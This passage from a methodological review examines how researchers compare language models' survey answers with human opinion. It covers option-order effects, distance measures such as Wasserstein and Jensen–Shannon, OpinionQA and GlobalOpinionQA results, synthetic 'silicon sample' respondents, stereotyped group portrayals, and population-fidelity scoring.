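With two options and *b* = 0.5, an option with *p* = 0.8 gets 90 per cent when it comes first, 40 per cent when it comes second and 65 per cent on average. Shuffling removes the advantage of coming first, but the average is still much closer to an even split than the 80 per cent that the content alone would produce.

This flattening can create false findings about whom a model represents. For example, a model might give four options 25 per cent each, while one group of people divides 30, 30, 20 and 20, and another divides 70, 10, 10 and 10. The total variation distances between the model and the two groups are 0.10 and 0.45, so the model appears to represent the first group far better, although its answers contain no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, both in the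 census data and in the opinion polls that earlier studies had used.

Their result offers a different explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models were closest to people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. Within the categories of income, ideology and religion, these groups' answers are the closest to a uniform distribution. The models poorly matched people over 65 and widowed people, whose answers are the furthest from uniform. Different companies' models would also resemble the same Americans if they all answered at random, whereas Santurkar and colleagues attributed the similarity between the models to similar training text.

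Larger assistants partly departed from the pattern. Instruction tuning made the spread of answers vary more from question to question, but it clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. On the Pew polls, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 assistants did not simply match the groups with the most even answers, at least before the researchers averaged over the different answer orders.

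Census questions are an odd test of opinion, and near-uniform answers to them are reasonable, since a model has no sex or income to report and the prompt did not assign it any. The same pattern on opinion polls is more damaging evidence. But these results all come from token probabilities after a multiple-choice prompt, the method that performed worst for Meister and colleagues, so they don't show that full answers from a current assistant are equally uninformative.

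### Order and wording in newer models

Newer models still show order effects, but their size varies a lot by model and question set. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude, Gemini and GPT models policy choices in random order. In one set of two-option questions, GPT picked the second option 61.8 per cent of the time, Claude 54.7 and Gemini 49.9. For GPT, moving an option from first to second place therefore raised its share by an average of about 24 points, which is larger than many of the political gaps researchers want to measure. In another set of two-option questions, all three models were within a quarter of a point of an even split.

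The direction of an order effect can also change with the form of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in six models, but GPT-5 mini leaned towards the last option by up to 23 points on yes-or-no questions and towards the first by up to 16 points when it restated a view in its own words.

A model's accuracy on exams is a poor guide to how much option order affects its survey answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 98.8 per cent of 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test with the options in their original order, and 98.7 per cent with them shuffled. A strong model can identify the right answer wherever it appears. Survey questions have no right answer, so a slight bias towards a position in the list can decide the response.

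Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, asking each version of each question 25 times. All nine favoured the option that came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when reversing the scale moved that answer from first place to last. Larger models were more consistent. After a change to the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution in over half the cases, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for the smallest Llama. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the scale together reduced consistency the most in nearly every model. An enlarged version of the study, which Kang cites, found the same preference for the last option in almost all of 18 models.

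Label and position influence a model's answers separately, so a preference for the letter A is compatible with a preference for the last option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a preference for A when they moved the letter to other positions in the list. According to a review in *GYROval* by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), the strength of these biases is well established, but their direction differs from model to model. A correction worked out on one model therefore can't simply be applied to another.

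Shifts of this kind can be larger than real cultural differences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the scale, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of the 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and these changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. Someone who tested only one layout could report that a model's answers resemble Germany's when another layout would have made them resemble Nigeria's.

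The answer format can also change a model's answer. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small assistants a story about a boy who fears failing mathematics and a girl who finds the class too easy. Asked who was bad at maths, one model chose "undetermined" from a list but answered "The boy" when it could reply freely. Across their tests, changing the format sometimes changed which model looked more biased.

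People's answers also depend on context, particularly the order of the questions. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50 per cent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 per cent did so when asked about him after Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68 per cent when he came first to 60 per cent when he came second. If a researcher asks a model a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this, although the human answers may still be affected by question order.

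### Controls

For options with no natural order, the researcher can rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. Five options then need only five versions, instead of the 120 needed to cover every possible order. A scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" should appear in that order in half the runs and in reverse in the other half. *Stance Drift* (2026) argues for keeping the usual positive-to-negative order because people see that order in real questionnaires. Reversing it moved the study's main result only from 0.570 to 0.584, but a researcher can't know that the effect is small without testing it.

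The wording of a prompt also needs to be varied, and repeating the same wording more times is no substitute. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) wrote 50 paraphrases of a customer's request for sneakers, split them into two sets and asked simulated shoppers whether they would buy the product. Both sets described the same product, so there was no real preference between them. Under some conditions, standard statistical tests still reported a preference in more than 80 per cent of trials, although the intended false-positive rate was 5 per cent. A paraphrase that made one simulated shopper more likely to buy tended to have the same effect on the others, so adding shoppers did not average out the effect of wording. To correct for this, Helm and Priebe average the shoppers' answers to each wording and treat that average as a single observation.

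The arithmetic explains why varied wordings are worth more than repeats. With *M* wordings and *R* runs of each, the squared standard error of the average is

σ_w²/M + σ_r²/(MR)

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. Suppose wordings differ by 10 points and the answers are split about evenly, which makes σ_r 50 points. A hundred runs of one wording give a standard error of 11.2 points, while five runs of each of 20 wordings give 5.5 for the same number of queries. Helm and Priebe likewise found that, for nearly every model, 20 wordings with five runs each detected real differences better than five wordings with 20 runs each.

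Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons of models with people. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on value-laden choices and found that the models kept broadly the same ranking across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. A stable ranking helps show which of two assistants is more traditional, but it is less useful for measuring how far either one is from the public, because that distance depends on the score itself.

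Finally, every comparison needs a uniform-random baseline, which gives each answer option the same probability. If the model's distance from the public is 0.30 and the baseline's is 0.25, the model matches the public less well than the baseline does. The researcher should calculate the baseline for each group separately, because a group with evenly spread answers is easy to match by chance. If the model and the baseline rank the groups in the same order, the model is probably "closest" to one of them because of how that group's answers are spread. Ahnert and colleagues also set a realistic upper limit on how well any model could do, by repeatedly drawing a third of the human respondents and measuring how closely their answers matched those of the full sample.

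## Scoring how far a model's survey answers are from people's

Researchers use a formula to turn the difference between a model's opinion distribution and people's into a number. The choice of formula matters because two common ones can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Jo cites a typical Pew question, which asks what priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education for the sake of future generations. Of those who answered, 53.8 per cent chose "a top priority", 34.0 per cent "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2 per cent "a lower priority" and 3.9 per cent "should not be done".

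### Four measures of distance

Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option *i* and qᵢ the model's share. In this notation, total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the options. If a model's answers match people's except that ten percentage points shift from "a top priority" to another option, the distance is 0.10 whether that option is the neighbouring one or "should not be done".

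Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model's shares predict people's answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people chose, which often happens when researchers sample only a few dozen replies. Swapping the model and the people in the formula also changes the result. These are serious flaws in a score, but the formula works well for training. Jo trained a model by minimising cross-entropy, which differs from this divergence only by a constant for each question.

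Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon distance also runs from 0 to 1. Some papers, such as *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026), omit the square root and call the result a divergence. This makes models look much closer to people. For a model that gives all four education answers equally often, the divergence is 0.14 and the distance is 0.37. A similarity score described as "one minus Jensen–Shannon" could therefore be 0.86 or 0.63.

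Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the options are. For *k* options in order, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

W = Σᵢ |(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − (q₁ + … + qᵢ)|, for i = 1 to k − 1

Suppose a model always answers "a top priority". Matching people's answers would require moving 34.0 per cent of the model's answers one step along the scale, 8.2 per cent two steps and 3.9 per cent three. The total work is 0.340 + 0.164 + 0.117 = 0.621 steps.

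Santurkar and colleagues preferred Wasserstein distance to total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence because most survey options have an order. They built their score for OpinionQA, their dataset of Pew questions, by dividing the distance by the longest possible move, subtracting the result from one and averaging over *n* questions:

S = (1/n) Σ [1 − W/(k − 1)]

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the model and the people always gave answers at opposite ends of the scale.

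The formula requires a position for every option, and researchers usually number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This treats the step from "a top priority" to an "important" one as equal to the step from "a lower priority" to "should not be done", although the second is arguably a bigger change in opinion. "Don't know" is a bigger problem because many questionnaires list it after "disagree strongly", so a careless researcher will score it as even stronger disagreement.

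### How the measure changes the ranking

Four imaginary models show how much the score depends on the formula. Three of them each give a single answer to the education question every time, and the fourth gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time.

| Model's answer | OpinionQA score (higher is closer) | Total variation (lower is closer) | Jensen–Shannon distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
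| Always "a top priority" | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Always "an important" priority | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Each answer equally often | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Always "should not be done" | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The model that always answers "a top priority" is closest to people on the OpinionQA score, while the uniform model is closest on the other two measures. The uniform model puts half its answers on the bottom two options, which only 12 per cent of people chose. That counts heavily against it when the measure includes distance along the scale, and much less when it doesn't. This disagreement between measures disappears on a yes-or-no question, because Wasserstein distance and total variation are then equal.

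The table also shows that a model can score well by always giving the same answer. It gets 0.79 even though it never gives the answers that 46 per cent of people chose. Among models that always give one answer, the one that gives people's median answer has the best OpinionQA score, and that score is high whenever most people are close to the median. It falls when people are polarised. If half of them chose the first of four options and half the last, any single answer would score 0.50 and uniform answers 0.83. A model can therefore have a high average score over many questions without ever varying its answer to any of them, particularly if people mostly agree on those questions.

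Measures that ignore order can also disagree with each other. Giarimpampa and colleagues had six models reproduce a published survey of 20 practitioners who handle computer-security alarms. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, all the models looked close to the practitioners, but chi-square divergence ranked them very differently and showed large errors for most. Chi-square divides each squared error by the share of people who chose that option, so errors on rare answers dominate. In the education example, moving ten points from "a top priority" to "should not be done" produces a chi-square nearly six times as large as moving them to the neighbouring option. This is because few people chose "should not be done"; the distance between options has no effect on chi-square.

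Merzlyakova and colleagues compromised on OpinionQA's gender questions by averaging the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances. The ranking of models can then depend on how the two distances are weighted. If both run from 0 to 1, equal weights put the uniform model ahead on the education question, but the always-"top priority" model overtakes it once Wasserstein distance has about two-thirds of the weight. Reporting the measures separately is clearer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, reports the OpinionQA score alongside two measures that don't account for the order of the answers.

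### OpinionQA

OpinionQA made this kind of scoring popular in 2023. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare nine models with the US public and with 60 groups within it. Across topics, the models were about as far from Americans' views as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

That comparison helps readers judge how large the distance is, but it doesn't mean the models were partisan, because a distance doesn't show which way the answers lean. A model that is much too certain of moderate views could be equally far from both parties.

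A researcher can also compare average positions to learn something about the direction of the difference. The Wasserstein distance in steps is never smaller than the difference between the two averages, and it equals that difference when all the answers have to move the same way. On the education question, people's average position is 1.62 and the always-"top priority" model's is 1.00. The difference of 0.62 accounts for the whole distance, so all of it reflects the model being more favourable to spending. When people are split equally between the two ends of the scale and a model spreads its answers evenly across the options, the averages are identical and the whole distance comes from the spread of the answers.

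Santurkar and colleagues also found that models' answers moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans after developers tuned the models on human feedback. This shift is harder to dismiss than the base models' resemblance to particular groups, but the spread of the answers may explain part of it too. Tuning tends to concentrate a model's answers on one option, which brings them closest to the groups that agree most on that option. These models are also several generations old, so their scores don't show how current assistants would score.

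### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They posed these questions to one of Anthropic's assistants and recorded the probability it gave each answer. A country's score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of that country's survey answers, averaged over questions.

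Ignoring order is reasonable for some of these questions. One asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue, and also offers "depends on the situation". Those options have no clear order. But on questions that run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", the score treats an answer one step away from people's the same as one at the opposite end of the scale.

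The human reference has two further weaknesses. The formula for a country's answers counts every respondent equally, without survey weights, although *Mind the Gap* did apply them to its Asian surveys. Respondents in different countries also answered different sets of questions, so a country's rank depends partly on which set it received.

Durmus and colleagues ran three experiments:

- With the questions in their original form, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
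- When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers moved towards that country's.
- When they put the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers did not become most like those of the people who speak the language. Asked in Russian, the model still resembled Americans more than Russians.

The first result partly reflects overconfidence. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. The share of people who chose it was 41 per cent in the United States, 49 per cent in Turkey and 83 per cent in Russia. The model is about 40 points away from Americans, and is nearest to them only because they chose the economy least often of the three.

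A model's answers can also move closer to a country's overall while misrepresenting its people on individual questions. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked to respond as a Russian. With that instruction, it answered "morally acceptable" only 0.5 per cent of the time, against 42.1 per cent of actual Russians. The instruction replaced an overly permissive answer with a stereotype. Average similarity to Russians' answers still rose across the whole set of questions, which is a good reason to read a sample of individual questions before trusting an average.

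### Results from 2026

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA are no longer fixed tests. For GlobalOpinionQA, *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 2,088 questions and 131 countries, while *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses 969 questions and 15 countries in one test and 560 questions in another. The second paper warns that its values are not comparable with those from other versions. Some versions average over countries, but others average over country-question pairs, which gives more weight to countries with more questions.

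*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) used the hardest questions from two datasets, 100 contentious ones from OpinionQA and the 100 from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree most, along with a survey about books. Liu, Kaneko and Chu told six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which group to represent. The models' stated percentages had an average total variation distance of 0.288 from people's answers.

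Liu and colleagues also used the OpinionQA score to compare three open-weight models with people's answers from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. Stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and token probabilities 0.77 to 0.80, but the two methods were about equally good at identifying people's most common answer. They differed in how evenly they spread responses across the options. Normalised entropy, where 1 is uniform, was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

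A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options can appear to represent a country well, even if it was trained on little data about that country. When Liu and colleagues named no country in the prompt, Mongolia's answers were the second-closest match to the percentages that OLMo 3.1 32B stated. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happen to be nearly uniform. Stated percentages can therefore produce the same false matches as token probabilities.

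As a remedy, Liu and colleagues mix the two distributions, with enough weight on the token probabilities that the mixture usually has the same most likely answer as they do. This moves Mongolia from second place to tenth and raises the average distance on the three main datasets from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is a useful check on a ranking, but it assumes that the token probabilities show how the model would behave, which is doubtful when the model writes a full answer.

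The most informative recent scores come from *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which used a smaller set of 59 four-option Pew questions about the economy, with answers from the whole public and six groups such as Democrats and Protestants. Claude Opus 4.6 stated percentages. Several open-weight models also answered each question 100 times in their own words, and another model assigned each reply to an option, matching a human annotator's choice 74 per cent of the time. The last column below converts the Wasserstein distance to the OpinionQA score by subtracting a third of the distance from one.

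| Source of answers | Total variation | Wasserstein distance, in steps | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, stated percentages | 0.142 | 0.267 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 32B base model, free answers | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.85 |
| Each option equally often | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B assistant, free answers | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.79 |

A uniform distribution over the answer options scores 0.81, so a score in the 0.80s is unimpressive on these questions. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates are about half as far from people's answers as the uniform distribution is, by either measure, which is a substantial improvement. But the model was asked to estimate public opinion, not to give its own answers. The survey also dates from 2019, so the model may have learned some of the published results.

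The choice of measure changes the conclusion about base models. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested whether three base models were closer than uniform answers to the responses of each of the seven populations. The models were closer in 20 of the 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. They tended to give answers near the ones people gave, but not in the same proportions.

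### Raising the score without changing the opinions

A model's score can also improve without any change in how it ranks the answers. Jo showed this with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 assistant by finding the single temperature that gave the lowest average Wasserstein distance across OpinionQA's questions. The average fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Changing the temperature alters the spread of a model's answers but can't reorder the options, so the model's most likely answer to every question stayed the same.

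Flattening a model's answer shares raises its score most when the model gives a high probability to an answer few people choose. Suppose a model gives the four education answers 3, 5, 12 and 80 per cent of the time, ranking them in the exact reverse of people's order. At a temperature of 4, those shares become 17, 20, 24 and 39 per cent, and the model's OpinionQA score rises from 0.31 to 0.59, although its ranking is still the reverse of people's.

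Jo's training on people's answers, described earlier, reached 0.13. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question gave 0.11, but this requires the human answers to that question, so it is useful only as a benchmark. Training did better than a single temperature, so it did more than change the spread of answers uniformly. But a single temperature alone gave 0.05 of the total improvement of 0.09.

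Two of Jo's other results also suggest that the training partly taught the model to spread its answers. Training on one topic improved the match on almost every other topic, even those with little obvious connection to it. Jo attributes this to links between opinions, such as politics and trust in institutions, which is plausible for some pairs. But the trained model also became less certain and less accurate on most subjects in a general-knowledge test where each question has one right answer. A general tendency to spread probability over the answer letters would explain both results.

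The units also matter when comparing such numbers. Jo's distances are probably already divided by the length of the scale, because a distance of 0.22 steps would mean that a tiny model's answers were closer to people's than Claude Opus 4.6's were. When distances are divided this way, uniform answers to Grief-Albert and colleagues' questions have a distance of 0.19, so Jo's untrained model may have been no closer to people than uniform answers.

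The best protection is to report the model's score at the single temperature that brings its answers closest to people's, and how often it ranks the options in the same order as people do. If an improvement disappears after this temperature adjustment, it came from a change in how spread out the model's answers were.

### Reference points and uncertainty

A score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Besides the uniform baseline and the upper limit set by resampling people, a useful reference is the score from always giving the best single answer to each question, which shows how high a model can score with no variety in its answers.

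Distances between groups of people are the easiest reference to interpret. If 60 per cent of one party and 40 per cent of another support a policy, the two parties score 0.80 against each other on that yes-or-no question. Santurkar and colleagues scored groups of Americans against the whole public with the same formula they used for models, so a reader can check whether a model is further from the public than a group such as Republicans is. This comparison is fair only if the groups and the model answered the same questions. For example, a model's distance on 100 contentious questions will look large next to a partisan gap averaged over a whole questionnaire.

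For surveys of experts, Giarimpampa and colleagues calculated how well people agreed with each other and, by shuffling the answers, how much agreement to expect by chance. Their six human experts disagreed widely, so a model that disagrees with one of them has not necessarily failed.

Small samples of people inflate the measured distance. On the education question, even a model that matched the population exactly would have an average total variation distance of about 0.06 from the answers of 100 randomly chosen respondents, and about 0.02 from those of 1,000. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, because a distance can't be negative. A model will therefore seem to represent groups with few respondents worse than groups with many, even if it matches both perfectly.

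The questions are a sample too, and a different selection would have given a different average. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw 59 questions at random from a set of 59, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the averages as the confidence interval.

When researchers compare two models, they should use the same draws for both, since a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the models' distances have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ across *n* questions and a correlation *r*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

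√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)/n]

With 59 questions, standard deviations of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error is 0.016. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give 0.036. The difference of 0.003 in total variation between the Olmo base model and uniform answers is well within either margin.

Separate significance tests for each model are a poor way to tell whether models respond differently to a prompt change. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested prompt changes on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one case the Wasserstein distance fell by 0.129, 0.009 and 0.065 respectively, and only GPT-5.4-mini's decrease remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. That alone wouldn't show that GPT-5.4-mini responded differently from Gemini, so the study compared the models'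 changes directly on the same resampled data. Of 24 such differences, 9 remained significant.

There are often fewer independent questions than results. Each of the 28,763 results in *Demographic Pluralism* pairs a country with one of only 2,088 questions, and an oddly worded question can distort the result for every country that answered it. Researchers should therefore resample questions, keeping all the countries' answers to each one together. If a questionnaire has ten questions about gun control, resampling whole topics is safer still.

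## Checking whether differences between groups are reproduced

A model can match a population's average exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose 20 per cent of rural residents, 50 per cent of suburban residents and 80 per cent of city residents support a new tram line, and the three groups are equally large. Overall support is 50 per cent. A model that answers "yes" half the time for every group also averages 50 per cent, so a comparison of overall averages would miss its failure to reproduce the 60-point gap between city and rural residents.

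Researchers often want to study the disagreement itself. Political scientists usually ask who holds an opinion and why, and a city council planning a tram line needs to know which neighbourhoods will object.

### Synthetic respondents

A synthetic respondent is a model answering a survey under a persona prompt, usually one that describes a real person. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person biography, with traits such as race, age, ideology and party, for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". Argyle and colleagues call the resulting answers a "silicon sample".

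Biographies from a representative survey correct one source of error. A model's overall prediction of the vote *V* combines its predictions for people with different backgrounds *B*:

P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) P(B)

Without a persona, the distribution of backgrounds, P(B), is that of the people who wrote the training text. Survey biographies replace it with the population's distribution, but they don't correct P(V | B), the model's prediction for each kind of person. The method therefore works only if the model's predictions for each group are accurate.

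GPT-3 correctly predicted how US survey participants voted in 85 to 89 per cent of cases, taking the candidate with the higher probability as its prediction. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1 per cent for 2012, when 40.4 per cent of participants voted Republican. The corresponding figures were 43.2 and 47.7 per cent for 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 per cent for 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended.

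But the biographies included each person's party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans in all three elections. For independents it was 59, 62 and 53 per cent, not much better than chance. High agreement is also easy to reach in a group that votes almost as a bloc, because group membership alone predicts most of its members' votes.

Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 list four words describing each party's supporters. Human judges thought 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's were written by people, and rated similar shares of both as extreme. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. GPT-3's lists therefore seemed just as human, but showed less clearly which group they were supposed to represent.

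Later results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a system that ranked personal-care products by purchase intent with about 90 per cent of the reliability people show when they answer twice. It also cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The results of that test varied substantially from question to question.

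### Lost variation and stereotyped groups

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test on the same US survey. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 the traits of 7,530 participants and had it rate various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). These "feeling thermometers" are about as close as an ordinary survey comes to measuring valence.

For all 11 groups that the survey also covered, ChatGPT's average was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient standard, since a standard deviation was about 20 points on some questions. Averaging also hid errors for each party. Synthetic Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and synthetic Republicans' feelings were similarly exaggerated. These errors were 10 to 20 points, so the synthetic data made the country look more hostile than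 it was.

ChatGPT's answers also varied too little. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a new survey would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change in partisan hostility since 2012. They got 129 from the human data and 16 from ChatGPT's. The required sample size grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change, and ChatGPT understated the standard deviation and overstated the change. A real survey of 16 people would detect the true change only about 15 per cent of the time.

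Synthetic answers can also reverse the relationship between a trait and an opinion. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each trait relates to warmth towards a group, holding the other traits constant. The human and synthetic estimates differed significantly in 48 per cent of cases, and 32 per cent of those, or about 15 per cent of all estimates, had opposite signs. A persona with only political traits was about as accurate as the full one, while a persona with only demographic traits was much less accurate for warmth towards parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians.

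Too little variation within groups can coexist with too much between them. For an answer *Y* and a group *G*, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

The total variance in answers is the average variance within groups plus the variance between group averages. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, people's answers about the tram have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.19 is within groups and 0.06 between them. If a model's answers show 0, 50 and 100 per cent support in the rural, suburban and city groups, the total is also 0.25, but 0.08 is within groups and 0.17 between them. Checking only the total variance would not reveal that the model has made the rural and city groups unanimous.

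*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) looked for stereotypes in free-text answers. It compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, using nine questions on subjects such as immigration. Some people answered as members of a group and others imitated a group they did not belong to, so the comparison can distinguish a model that writes like the group from one that writes like outsiders imagining it.

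When asked what life is like for a group, the models wrote texts that were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, explained its view of immigration by "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues did not find this problem on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

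Their explanation is that web text rarely identifies its author's background, and when a text mentions a group by name, an outsider may well have written it. They therefore tried using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt instead of the label "Black man", which often brought the answers closer to those of real group members. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied. Neither technique solved the problem. All four models date from 2023.

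Wang and colleagues attribute the lost variety to training that rewards likely text. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, derive a similar result formally. Suppose a share pᵢ of people hold opinion *i*, the model expresses it with probability qᵢ, and training rewards the model for matching the opinion of a user it knows nothing about. The chance of a match is

Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

which is highest when the model always gives the most common opinion. If people divide 60 to 40, answering in those proportions matches 52 per cent of users, while always siding with the majority matches 60 per cent.

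This derivation is sound, but it does not describe how developers train base models. That training minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's proportions equal those in the training text. The argument fits post-training better, because developers may then reward whichever answer most raters prefer.

### Machine bias

If training data favoured particular groups, a model should represent those groups best on most subjects. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found a less consistent pattern. They used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged rare combinations until every group had at least 20 people. This left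 687 groups for three questions and 639 for ideology.

The models' answers were worse than the predictions of a simple regression on the same traits, and only slightly better than randomly reassigning the groups' answers. They also varied too little between groups. On the happiness question, the median Wasserstein distance between two groups (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.115 for people and 0.033 for the model Mixtral 8x7B.

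A model whose answers barely vary will be most accurate for groups near its usual answer. In the tram example, a model that gives every group 50 per cent support represents suburban residents perfectly. If it gave every group 75 per cent support for a new stadium, it would seem to favour whichever group liked stadiums most. Boelaert and colleagues found that a group's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95 per cent of the variation in error. This distance mattered more than the group's demographic traits in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

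They call this pattern "machine bias", because the groups a model represents best change from topic to topic. Uniform answers produce similar false matches, but here the model's usual answer can be anywhere on the scale. If a model represents young women best on one question, that is therefore weak evidence that it favours them in general.

### Measuring population fidelity

Adding variation would not help if the model assigned it to the wrong groups. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) therefore separately score accuracy for each group, the amount of variation between groups, and the structure of that variation. Let sᵢ be the distribution of people's answers in group *i*, mᵢ the model's distribution for that group, and *d* the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum possible value. On a yes-or-no question, *d* is the difference between the two shares of "yes".

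Accuracy is one minus the average error over the *n* groups:

Accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ d(sᵢ, mᵢ)

For the amount of variation, which Da Silva and colleagues call adaptability, the researcher measures the distance between every pair of groups and divides the model's median distance by people's:

A = median d(mᵢ, mⱼ) / median d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The score is the smaller of *A* and 1/*A*, so a model that halves the differences between groups and one that doubles them both score 0.5. If *A* is zero, the score is also zero.

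Structure is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. It compares rankings, so it is high when the pairs of groups that are furthest apart among people are also furthest apart in the model's answers. Negative correlations count as zero. The full score is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product.

The table applies this to the tram question, where people's support is 20, 50 and 80 per cent. Every model in the table averages 50 per cent.

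| Model's support: rural, suburban, city | Accuracy | Amount of variation | Structure | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 50, 100 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50, 20, 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 80, 50, 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

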